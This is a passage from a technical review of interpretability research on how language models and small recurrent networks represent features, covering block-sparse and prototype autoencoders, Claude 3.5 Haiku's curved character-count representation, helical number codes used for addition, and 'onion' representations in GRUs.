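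Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that ordinary SAEs differ between runs because their objective depends only on the activations at one layer and not on how the model transforms them. They prove that one can recover the eigenvalues of a linear description of the layer-to-layer changes. These eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates and serve as a fingerprint of the model, but they don't give a readable list of features.

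### Blocks of directions in language models

The block-sparse design is closely related to quadratic latents. If a block consists of two perpendicular directions u and v, the squared length of its code is (u·x)² + (v·x)², the same quantity as the distance latent. This length determines whether the block is active. The block also keeps the two coordinates, so it retains the sign and can rebuild x itself.

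*Structuring Sparsity* tests three versions of this design on artificial sums of known manifolds. Single blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance in the manifold they matched, compared with about 53% for an SAE latent. Its tests on real networks use vision models. In the image classifier InceptionV1, earlier researchers had found a family of neurons that each respond to curves at certain orientations. One block responded at every orientation. As the orientation turned through a full circle, the block's output circled once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third, and these motions accounted for 89% of its variance. A feature with one degree of freedom can therefore need six dimensions, and the distance latent would describe only part of it.

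Dalili and Mahdavi ran the main test on language models. For GPT-2, they trained an autoencoder with 4,096 groups of six directions and allowed 20 groups to be active per token. An extra penalty encourages each group to use fewer dimensions when six aren't necessary. They compared this autoencoder with SAEs with the same total number of directions.

| Measure on GPT-2 | Groups | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
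| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption occurs when the main latent for a feature stays off or weak because other latents partly represent that feature instead. For example, a latent for words that begin with "s" might stay off for "short" because the latent for "short" also represents its first letter. The fourth row measures how well a simple classifier could identify a member of a family, such as which weekday a text mentions, using either one group or up to six SAE latents. Groups did much better, which suggests that they keep the members of a family together. However, their advantage on family absorption depends on their size. With two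 directions per group, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best SAE.

In Mistral 7B, a single group contained a complete ring of months in calendar order. To test whether the model uses such groups, Dalili and Mahdavi removed the month group's subspace from activations in prompts that call for a month name. The total probability of month names fell from 86% to 41%, while removing other subspaces hardly changed it. In other prompts, adding a vector from the group's subspace raised this probability from 6% to 79%. Weekdays gave similar results. So the model uses the subspace to predict that a month comes next, but these tests don't show that it uses the order of the months within the group.

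A group can also combine several features. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw the same problem in artificial data, where a three-dimensional block sometimes absorbed three unrelated one-dimensional features. Training didn't sort the features into blocks of the right size even when the autoencoder had a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks. Larger blocks tended to have longer codes, so they were selected as active too often. When they corrected for length, one-dimensional blocks were selected too often instead.

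They also investigated why some manifolds are split between two blocks. Changing the number of blocks made no difference, but allowing more active blocks than there were active features increased the splitting. With twice as many, every feature was split. They followed pairs of blocks through training and found that both start to learn the same feature at about the same time, then drift apart until they cover nearly perpendicular parts of it. They don't fully understand why.

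Their remedy goes through the blocks from the longest code to the shortest and skips any block that overlaps noticeably with one already accepted. If two blocks come to overlap heavily, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other. On artificial data with features that tend to occur together, this raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. Nobody has reported testing it on a language model.

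### Prototypes, regions and polynomial decoders

Hindupur and colleagues propose SpaDE, an autoencoder based on a different geometry. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and the latent's strength depends on how close the activation is to that point. SpaDE then sets most of the strengths to zero and makes the rest sum to 1. On artificial data, it captured a concept that no flat boundary could separate from the others.

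For the two circles of radius 1 and 2, one prototype at the origin and five evenly spaced at radius 3 would be enough to separate them. Every "no" is closest to the central prototype, so the "no" answers share one latent, while the "yes" answers are still split among the other five. Distance-based latents can thus enclose a region that an SAE latent can't, but the incentive to tile remains.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies an older statistical method, the mixture of factor analyzers, to language models. It divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions along which points in the region vary. The method assumes that each activation comes from one region. This suits a feature that dominates the activation, but if a text mentions both Monday and the colour red, and the model adds the two features together, the sum may lie in neither feature's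 region. In the artificial test in *Structuring Sparsity*, the method recovered only 38% of the variance in each manifold. Adding up the contributions of several regions raised this to 88%, but the test data were constructed as sums of manifolds, which favoured methods that add.

*PolySAE* (2026) keeps the ordinary sparse encoder but makes the decoder nonlinear by adding terms for products of two or three latents. These terms could represent a meaning that arises only from a combination, such as "hot" and "dog" together. To limit the number of parameters, the decoder compresses the latents into a smaller set of mixtures before multiplying them. Setting the product terms to zero gives a standard SAE. The latents are still linear detectors, so PolySAE can model how features combine but wouldn't give the two-circle variable its own latent.

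The packed number t, which stores x in its first decimal place and y in the rest, remains difficult for all these methods. As t goes from 0 to 1, y climbs from 0 to 1 ten times, but a quadratic function of t can turn only once. A block would hold t without separating x from y. Prototypes could mark the ten places where y is close to 0.9, one for each value of x, but nothing in the autoencoder would indicate that they belong together.

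## Curved representations of character counts and numbers

Researchers have plotted many curved representations in language models, but in most cases they haven't traced how the model uses them. Two exceptions are the curve that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count the characters in a line of text and the helix that several models use to represent numbers.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

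Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model needs to know how many characters the line already has, how wide the lines are, and how long the next word will be. But the model receives only tokens, which don't come with their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

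In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 with the space before it, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits. For larger experiments, they removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

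They began with the latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million latents tracked the number of characters since the last line break. Each was active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count grew. Two or three were active at a time.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. It took six principal components to capture 95% of the variance in these averages, whereas one would capture nearly all of it if the model stored the count along a straight line. In these six dimensions the averages form a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three. Reconstructing the activations from the ten latents alone gave almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

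A linear probe can still predict the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Someone relying on that result could easily mistake the curved representation for a straight line.

Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve. (An attention layer has several heads, each comparing tokens through its own matrices.) Each of the important heads in layer 0 estimates the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. A single head's output lies almost along a straight ray, but different heads cover different ranges, so their sum is curved. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

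Two interventions show that later layers use the curve. Removing its subspace from an early layer made the model's predictions substantially worse only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace, in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

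### From the curve to a decision

The model represents line width on a second curve, at the line-break tokens. To work out how much room is left on a line, it has to compare the two curves. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, whose matrices rotate one curve relative to the other.

To see why this works, suppose both curves are the same circle, with count i at angle ωi and width k at angle ωk. A head that rotates the counts by a further ωε gives the earlier line break an attention score of

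cos(ω(k − i − ε)).

The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model instead stored both numbers along a straight line, the score would be a multiple of i·k, which rises steadily with either number and has no peak near the end of a line of text.

A single boundary head leaves some distances ambiguous. For example, one head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and their outputs sum to a new curve that represents the number of characters remaining. This curve lies close to a plane, with two components capturing 92% of its variance.

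Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. If one number is plotted against the other, a diagonal line separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary in three dimensions on real activations. Given a random position that should have a line break and a random one that shouldn't, it ranked the first higher 91% of the time. So the model uses curved representations to produce an arrangement in which a linear rule can determine whether to break the line.

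They also used their account to construct what they call a visual illusion. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in listings of changes to source code they attend to the string "@@", after which a count may need to restart. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt redirected these heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Of 180 two-character strings, most had only a moderate effect. A few had a large effect, and most of those came from code, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that changed the heads' attention more also tended to change the prediction more. These results strongly support the mechanism, because it led the researchers to anticipate an error they would otherwise have had little reason to look for.

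Some steps remain unexplained, including how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length and how it handles words made of several tokens.

### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce these results with 1,000 web documents cut into lines of at most 150 characters.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best linear probe, R² | Variance in three components |
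|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 (layer 11) | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 (layer 5) | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 (layer 6) | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 (layer 6) | 79% |

All of these models except GPT-2 have a smooth curve on which the positions appear in order. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, SAE latents again respond to particular ranges of positions, and the subspace they span contains nearly the whole curve. Pythia 410M is far better at the task than the largest GPT-2, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can do it. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more.

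The results also differed from Haiku's. The best layer for a probe was never one of the first two, and in one model it was layer 18. The probes were less accurate than Haiku's, and the curve usually needed only three components, where Haiku's needed six.

The test itself could explain some of these differences. Every document had the same line width, so the number of characters remaining was always 150 minus the count, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other. The curves might represent either quantity, or a mixture. T-Tech also didn't intervene on the activations, so the reproduction supports the claim that the curve exists in open models, but not the rest of the mechanism.

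### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, mainly GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They noticed that one component of a number's activation grows roughly in proportion to the number, while others repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They combined these patterns in a formula for the activation of the number a,

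h(a) = C·B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine values: a itself, and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fitted by linear regression, maps these values into activation space. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix. Here four circles share one line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalised helix. The number 37, for example, is seven tenths of the way round the circle with period 10 and 37 hundredths of the way round the circle with period 100.

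To test whether the models use the helix, they gave a model a sum such as 12 + 25 and replaced the activation of 12 with the point for 37 on the fitted helix. They then measured how much this raised the logit of 62, the new correct answer. They compared the helix with the real activation of 37, its top nine principal components, and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the average increase for GPT-J at the best layer.

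| Task | Real activation | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| 1.5 × a | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix preserves most of what the model uses for addition and subtraction. On the other three tasks, it does worse than the principal components, so the models probably store numbers with some structure that the helix does not capture. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no useful effect, so the helix is unlikely to work just because its formula is flexible.

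Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by rotation, a method that earlier researchers had described in small networks and named the Clock algorithm. For 37 + 25, the model starts seven tenths of the way round the circle with period 10 and moves a further five tenths. The total is one full turn plus two tenths, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, the same addition gives 62 hundredths. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert this into an answer.

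Adding numbers along a straight line, though simpler than using a curve, would require extremely precise representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Circles with short periods help because they put neighbouring numbers far apart.

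The main gap in this account is the addition step. Combining two angles requires products, as in the identity cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b, and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find where GPT-J computes these products. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

### Later work on addition

Feucht and colleagues, who showed that Llama 3.1 8B also uses ordinary addition for months and weekdays, have partly filled this gap. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that write to the subspace for the sum. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on additions from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to the correct position on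 the circle for that period.

Each of these neurons multiplies two readings of the activation. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of them take one reading mainly from each input, which gives the kind of product the identity requires. In plain additions, however, both readings mix the two inputs, so it is unclear whether the model uses the identity. When Feucht and colleagues moved the activation around these circles, the model's answers changed as predicted, but only after they enlarged the circles tenfold. Other information in the activation probably affects the answer too.

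*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a rival view, in which models add with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules rather than one algorithm. The two views overlap. For example, one of the 28 neurons in Llama responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, which is a heuristic by itself but also part of the circle with period 2.

A repeating pattern may also prove little about how a model represents numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that the periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system they examined, including simple word embeddings. The same periods appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in text, with no model involved. The researchers also trained several networks on the same data and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect,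 a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored no better than chance, although its period-10 pattern was stronger.

This can happen because the pattern depends only on the average embedding for each last digit. If the embeddings of individual numbers vary widely around these averages, the ten groups overlap. The periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark observed are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and most of the support for the helix comes from their interventions.

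### Steering along curves in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues surveyed more everyday concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, and not all of the representations are strongly curved. They describe the shapes for temperature, age, text formality and sentence length as lines. Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it, and places form a branching tree.

To steer the model, the researchers divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 parts and averaged the activations in each part. They then moved an activation from one average to the next in small steps. For temperature, the prompt ended with "which is", and they tracked the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot". These probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

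The path consists of short straight pieces, so it stays close to the curve. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two points 30 degrees apart is 0.97 from the centre, but the midpoint between two opposite points is the centre itself, which represents no value. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a problem with long straight steps. A model's predictions followed a normal distribution over numbers with a standard deviation of 100, and the activations for different means lay on a curve. Moving in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 made the distribution much too wide by the time its mean reached 500, whereas moving along the curve shifted the mean and kept the width about right.

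How much this matters depends on the curvature. *PersonaManifold* (2026) compares ways of steering a model from one personality to another. Following the curve gave more coherent intermediate personalities, but where the curve was almost straight, all methods worked about equally well. The paper recommends following the curve when the distance along it is more than 1.2 times the straight-line distance. About 60% of random pairs met this condition. On a circle, two points reach this ratio when they are nearly 120 degrees apart.

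### Why curves form

One reason for the curvature is that a model has to keep many values apart in few dimensions. Suppose it stores 150 counts and needs neighbouring counts to be at least 1 unit apart to distinguish them despite noise. On a straight line centred on the origin, the counts at the ends are about 75 units from it. Vectors this long are a problem for transformers, which rescale activations before each layer. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would keep the vectors short but take 150 dimensions.

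A circle needs a radius of only 24. With six dimensions, the curve can go around a circle once in the first two, twice in the next two, and three times in the last two, with all three circles the same size. Every point can then be within about 11 units of the origin. The extra turns appear as ripples in a three-dimensional plot of the curve.

These ripples have a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The activation for a given count is similar to those for neighbouring counts, dissimilar to those somewhat further away, and slightly similar again to those further still. The researchers reproduced ringing in a simulation without a language model, in which each of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled all the others.

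For words such as the names of months, the statistics of text offer another explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur near each other, relative to chance, depends mostly on the time between them. March and April go together about as often as August and September. They then proved what this implies for word embeddings, simple models that give each word one vector and learn only from such co-occurrences:

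1. Put the co-occurrence strengths of the months in a table. Each entry depends only on the distance between two months.
2. The principal components of the embeddings are the eigenvectors of this table, and for a cyclic concept these are sines and cosines.
3. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by σ, the nth pair of components forms a circle that the months go round n times. Its size is proportional to √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)).

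This size shrinks as n grows, so the first two components form a plain circle and the later ones add ripples. For a sequence that doesn't repeat, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open loop. Both predicted shapes matched those found in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of larger language models.

The theory also explains why linear probes can read values so accurately from curved representations. A probe can add up sines of different frequencies to approximate a straight line, and each additional frequency improves the approximation. An accurate linear probe for a year or a character count therefore does not prove that the model stores the value along a line.

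In another test, Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are associated with particular seasons. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August". Adding a handful of seasonal words recovered the order, but adding unrelated number words did not.

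The proofs cover only word embeddings, where each word has a fixed vector. In a language model, the representation of "May" depends on whether the context shows that it is a month, and the theory doesn't describe how that happens. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result to other kinds of symmetry. It proves that if a family of words has co-occurrence statistics with a given symmetry, that symmetry determines which mathematical functions make up the embeddings, as it does for the circle of months.

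Co-occurrence can't directly explain the character-count curve, because the count isn't a word in the text and the model has to compute it. But the mathematics is similar, because in both cases the similarity between two values should depend on how far apart they are. Sines and cosines are the best way to approximate such similarities in a few dimensions. For Haiku's count curve, they captured at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) make the related proposal that the cosine similarity between activations reflects distances within the concept itself. They found similar ripples for colours, dates and years.

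### Many latents or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a continuous curve and ten latents with overlapping ranges are two descriptions of the same object. The descriptions have different uses.

The researchers needed the latents to find the mechanism. They had first studied line breaking with only probes and interventions, and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For example, they hadn't expected the model to store the line width only at line breaks, and some of their probes were for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Latents can also describe steps that have no obvious numerical scale, such as the choice of "aluminum" as the next word. But the latents were hard to interpret. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks until tests on artificial text showed how they differed, and T-Tech found that automatic descriptions of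 such latents often missed their role.

The curve gives a simpler account of the computation, in which a boundary head performs one rotation. Describing the same head in terms of latents would require listing how strongly each latent for the count interacts with each latent for the line width. Gurnee and colleagues call the unnecessary complication of such a description in pieces a "complexity tax". After finding the first boundary head, they also used the curve to predict correctly that there had to be others with different offsets, because one head couldn't produce a curved output.

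In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into similar ranges, perhaps because the start of the line gives them a fixed point. Latents would describe the curve poorly if every new dictionary divided it differently, as the SAEs tested by Bhalla and colleagues did. The similar ranges are also some evidence that larger dictionaries won't keep dividing a curve more finely. The agreement wasn't complete, since some latents covered the same range of counts but responded to different line widths.

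How much a curve adds to a list of separate values also depends on whether the model uses the positions between them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to GPT-J's representations of numbers, leaving out numbers that end in 3, and the omitted numbers fell roughly where the curve predicted. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weekdays form separate clusters, so a curve through them may include positions that the model never uses.

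## Representations that no linear subspace isolates

The curves for character counts and numbers each lie in a small linear subspace that a researcher can read or swap. A strictly nonlinear variable, like y in the packed number t, has no such subspace. The clearest real example comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat a sequence.

### Repeating a sequence from memory

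A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector, its state, which it updates at every step. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which compute

h_t = (1 − z_t)·h_(t−1) + z_t·u_t.

Here h_t is the state after token t, and u_t is new content computed from that token and the old state. For each coordinate, the gate z_t has a value between 0, which keeps the old content, and 1, which overwrites it with the new content.

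The network, a GRU, reads one to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of 30, followed by a marker that means "start repeating". It must then output the same symbols in the same order, and each symbol it outputs becomes its next input. Since a GRU can't look back at earlier tokens, its state at the end of the input must hold the whole sequence. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers. On new sequences, the smallest networks were right 95% of the time, and those with 128 or more numbers were almost always right.

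### Distributed alignment search

To find out how the state stores each symbol, they used a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Atticus Geiger and others had developed. It's needed because single neurons rarely correspond to single variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. No group of its neurons matched intermediate variables such as "the objects in the first pair are equal", but the variables appeared after a rotation of the layer's coordinates. DAS learns such a rotation from swaps:

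1. Take two inputs, such as the base sequence "x d y c" and the source sequence "b k a m". Copying positions 1 and 3 from the source should make the network output "b d a c".
2. Multiply both states by a rotation matrix R to express them in new coordinates.
3. In the base state, replace the coordinates assigned to positions 1 and 3 with those from the source. Then rotate back.
4. Let the network continue from the altered state and compare its output with "b d a c". Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the error, keeping the network's own weights frozen.

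As a formula, the altered state is

h′ = Rᵀ[(I − Π)·R·h_base + Π·R·h_source],

where Π keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Researchers usually fix the number of chosen coordinates in advance. Csordás and colleagues also learned which coordinates belong to which position, because a network might give more space to the first symbol, which every sequence has, than to the ninth. Each coordinate could belong to one position or to none.

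### Three hypotheses

Csordás and colleagues tested three accounts of the state in turn. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the intended output.

| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Position marked by magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

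They first expected each position to have its own linear subspace. The two largest sizes fit this account well, but the smaller networks didn't.

They then looked for subspaces that each store a pair of neighbouring symbols, such as "bd", "da" and "ac" for the sequence "b d a c". Such pairs would help a network that receives its own output, since after producing "d" it could find the pair that starts with "d" and output the other member. If a symbol repeats, several pairs may start with it, and the network would need another way to choose between them. The pair account worked for networks of size 256 and partly for size 128, but it failed for the two smallest sizes.

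To check whether DAS itself fails on small networks, they also trained GRUs that did not receive their own outputs. In these networks, swapping pairs worked 95% of the time at size 64, which shows that DAS can find subspaces in a state that small. The check is less informative at size 48, where swapping pairs worked only 18% of the time and the networks performed poorly on the task.

In a network of size 1,024, the gates of different coordinates closed sharply at different positions, so each symbol was stored in its own coordinates. In a network of size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Based on this difference, Csordás and colleagues proposed another explanation, that the small networks mark a symbol's position by the magnitude of its vector rather than its direction. They call this an onion representation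 because the network has to peel off the larger layers to reach the smaller ones.

To test it, they replaced the symbol at position j by computing

h′ = h + s_j·(e_new − e_old),

where e is a learned vector for each symbol and s_j is a learned scale that mostly decays exponentially with j. This worked 87% of the time at size 64. When they removed the learned decay, the figure fell to 21%.

The 83% and 0% at size 48 aren't quite comparable, because the test of one subspace per position replaced about half the symbols at once, while the magnitude test replaced one. But the test with pairs also replaced one symbol at a time, and it worked only 1% of the time. More importantly, the magnitude intervention also succeeds 94% of the time at size 1,024, where linear subspaces clearly exist. The scale s_j has a separate value for every coordinate, so it can reproduce the effect of gates that close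 at different times. The intervention's success alone is therefore weak evidence of an onion, and the case for an onion in the small networks depends on the failure of the linear swaps.

Probes on the networks of size 64 support that case. A linear probe had an accuracy of 1%, and an ordinary nonlinear probe with a hidden layer also missed the code, reaching only 4%. A probe designed to remove one symbol at a time reached 97%.

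### A two-symbol example

An appendix to the same paper describes a simplified onion in which each symbol has 0.4 times the scale of the one before. Suppose there are two symbols, with vectors A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The state for AB is then (1, 0) + 0.4·(0, 1) = (1, 0.4). The four possible sequences give these states:

| Sequence | State (x, y) | x − y |
|---|---|---|
| BB | (0, 1.4) | −1.4 |
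| BA | (0.4, 1) | −0.6 |
| AB | (1, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| AA | (1.4, 0) | 1.4 |

To decode AB, the network outputs the symbol with the larger coordinate, which is A. It then subtracts (1, 0), leaving (0, 0.4), so it outputs B. For AA, the subtraction leaves (0.4, 0), so it outputs A again. In longer sequences, the scales continue as 0.16, 0.064 and so on. The scales of all the later symbols add up to less than 0.67, so they can't outweigh the first. The ninth symbol has a scale of about 0.0007, so numerical precision limits how long the sequence can be.

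The four states lie on one line, and in the order of the table their second symbols are B, A, B, A. No single threshold separates the A's from the B's, so a linear probe for the second symbol classifies at most three of the four states correctly. The first symbols are B, B, A, A, so a linear probe for the first symbol can classify all four correctly.

Yet a linear swap fails for both symbols. Copying the second symbol of BA into AB should give AA, raising x − y from 0.6 to 1.4. But x − y is −0.6 in BA, and swapping any linear subspace either moves x − y towards that value or leaves it unchanged. Copying the first symbol instead should give BB, where x − y is −1.4, but no swap can move x − y past −0.6.

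An onion representation meets only one of Olah's two conditions for mathematical linearity. The symbols combine by addition, but shrinking a symbol's vector changes the feature rather than weakening it. For example, multiplying the vector for A by 0.4 turns "A in first position" into "A in second position".

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) describes such states as sums of products, each combining a vector for a symbol with a vector for its position. If the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can extract the symbol at any position. In the simplified onion, the position vectors are the numbers 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. These all lie on one line, so no linear map can select one position and ignore the rest.

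Zhang and McCoy also trained recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. In some GRUs and LSTMs, linear probes could not fully recover the symbols at certain positions. But when Zhang and McCoy replaced the state with a fitted sum of products, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average. A state can therefore be a sum of products even when a linear probe cannot fully recover the symbols from it.

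Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small GRUs learned onions to save space. Thirty symbols in nine positions need 270 distinguishable directions, whereas an onion needs only 30. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks of size 64 that didn't receive their own outputs solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe could read their states with 89% accuracy. Feeding each output back into the network also seems to matter, because the output identifies the symbol to subtract.

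### Do transformers do the same?

Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion representations could also occur in transformers, but they didn't test this. They point out that fitting many features into a small residual stream could favour compact codes. However, a model can only read an onion's contents in order, so onions would suit few of the things a language model does.

Transformers also have less need to pack a sequence into one vector, because attention can read the activations of earlier tokens. They do sometimes gather several items in one vector, and Zhang and McCoy tested such a case. They gave three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", and trained linear probes on the activation at the full stop. The probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy in all three models. The sentences used only 77 occupations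 and five verbs, which is very little information for a vector with thousands of dimensions, so the test doesn't show what happens when dimensions are scarce.

Another difference is normalisation, which rescales activations before each layer and so makes their length a poor place to store information. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that normalisation keeps activations within a narrow range of lengths, and that changing their direction affects behaviour more than changing their length.

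This doesn't rule out an onion. The states for AB and BA differ only in direction, so they remain distinct after rescaling. Rescaling erases the difference between A, at (1, 0), and AA, at (1.4, 0), but a model could preserve it by keeping a constant component elsewhere in the activation for comparison. Normalisation might even help with peeling, because it enlarges the small remainder. Csordás and colleagues included a normalisation step in their peeling probe and found that it greatly sped up training.

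In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that no causal variable was known to have a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. They knew about the onions, which Geiger had helped discover, and they counted the weekday circles as multi-dimensional but linear. They also mentioned a disputed case in a transformer trained on Othello games, which isn't a pretrained large language model. A September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues still lists onions only in GRUs.

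*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong linear claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but its version of the claim also requires the directions to be universal, scalable and disentangled. A feature can fail those requirements without being strictly nonlinear.

The lack of examples is only moderate evidence that none exist, because most methods for testing what a model uses search only linear subspaces. Several other results might be examples, but none is convincing yet.

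### Codes that use length

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the length of an activation encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The hypothesis covers only models that use LayerNorm, the standard form of normalisation. Even if changing the length disrupts grammar, the model might also store depth along a direction. Hewitt and Manning (2019) give some reason to expect this, since they recovered distances in such trees from a linear transformation of activations in earlier models. An activation's length may also be linearly readable, as its square was in the models that Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied.

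*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares what probes can read from the direction and from the length of activations in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Linear probes did nearly as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes that received only the length were close to chance. This is good evidence against length codes for the tested concepts. But linear probes could already read all of those concepts, so the test wasn't a search for concepts that they miss. It also used only the length of the whole activation, and a probe that receives only that length could miss, for example, the two-circle variable.

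But a variable of this kind is strictly nonlinear only if the angle in its plane carries other information. The angle carries none in the two-circle example, so a researcher could swap the whole plane without changing anything else.

### Gains from nonlinear searches

Other candidates come from replacing the rotation in DAS with a more flexible function. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for locating variables in language models, including two nonlinear extensions of DAS. One task was to change the country that Llama 3.1 8B associates with a city. Averaged over layers, ordinary DAS succeeded 58% of the time and each extension 70%. But for the carried digit in two-digit addition, the one extension tested scored 53% and ordinary DAS 54%.

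The gain on countries doesn't establish a nonlinear representation. One extension adds a small MLP only during training, so the MLP may just have helped the search find a better linear subspace. Arad and colleagues themselves ask for more controls to show that such methods isolate variables that are really in the model.

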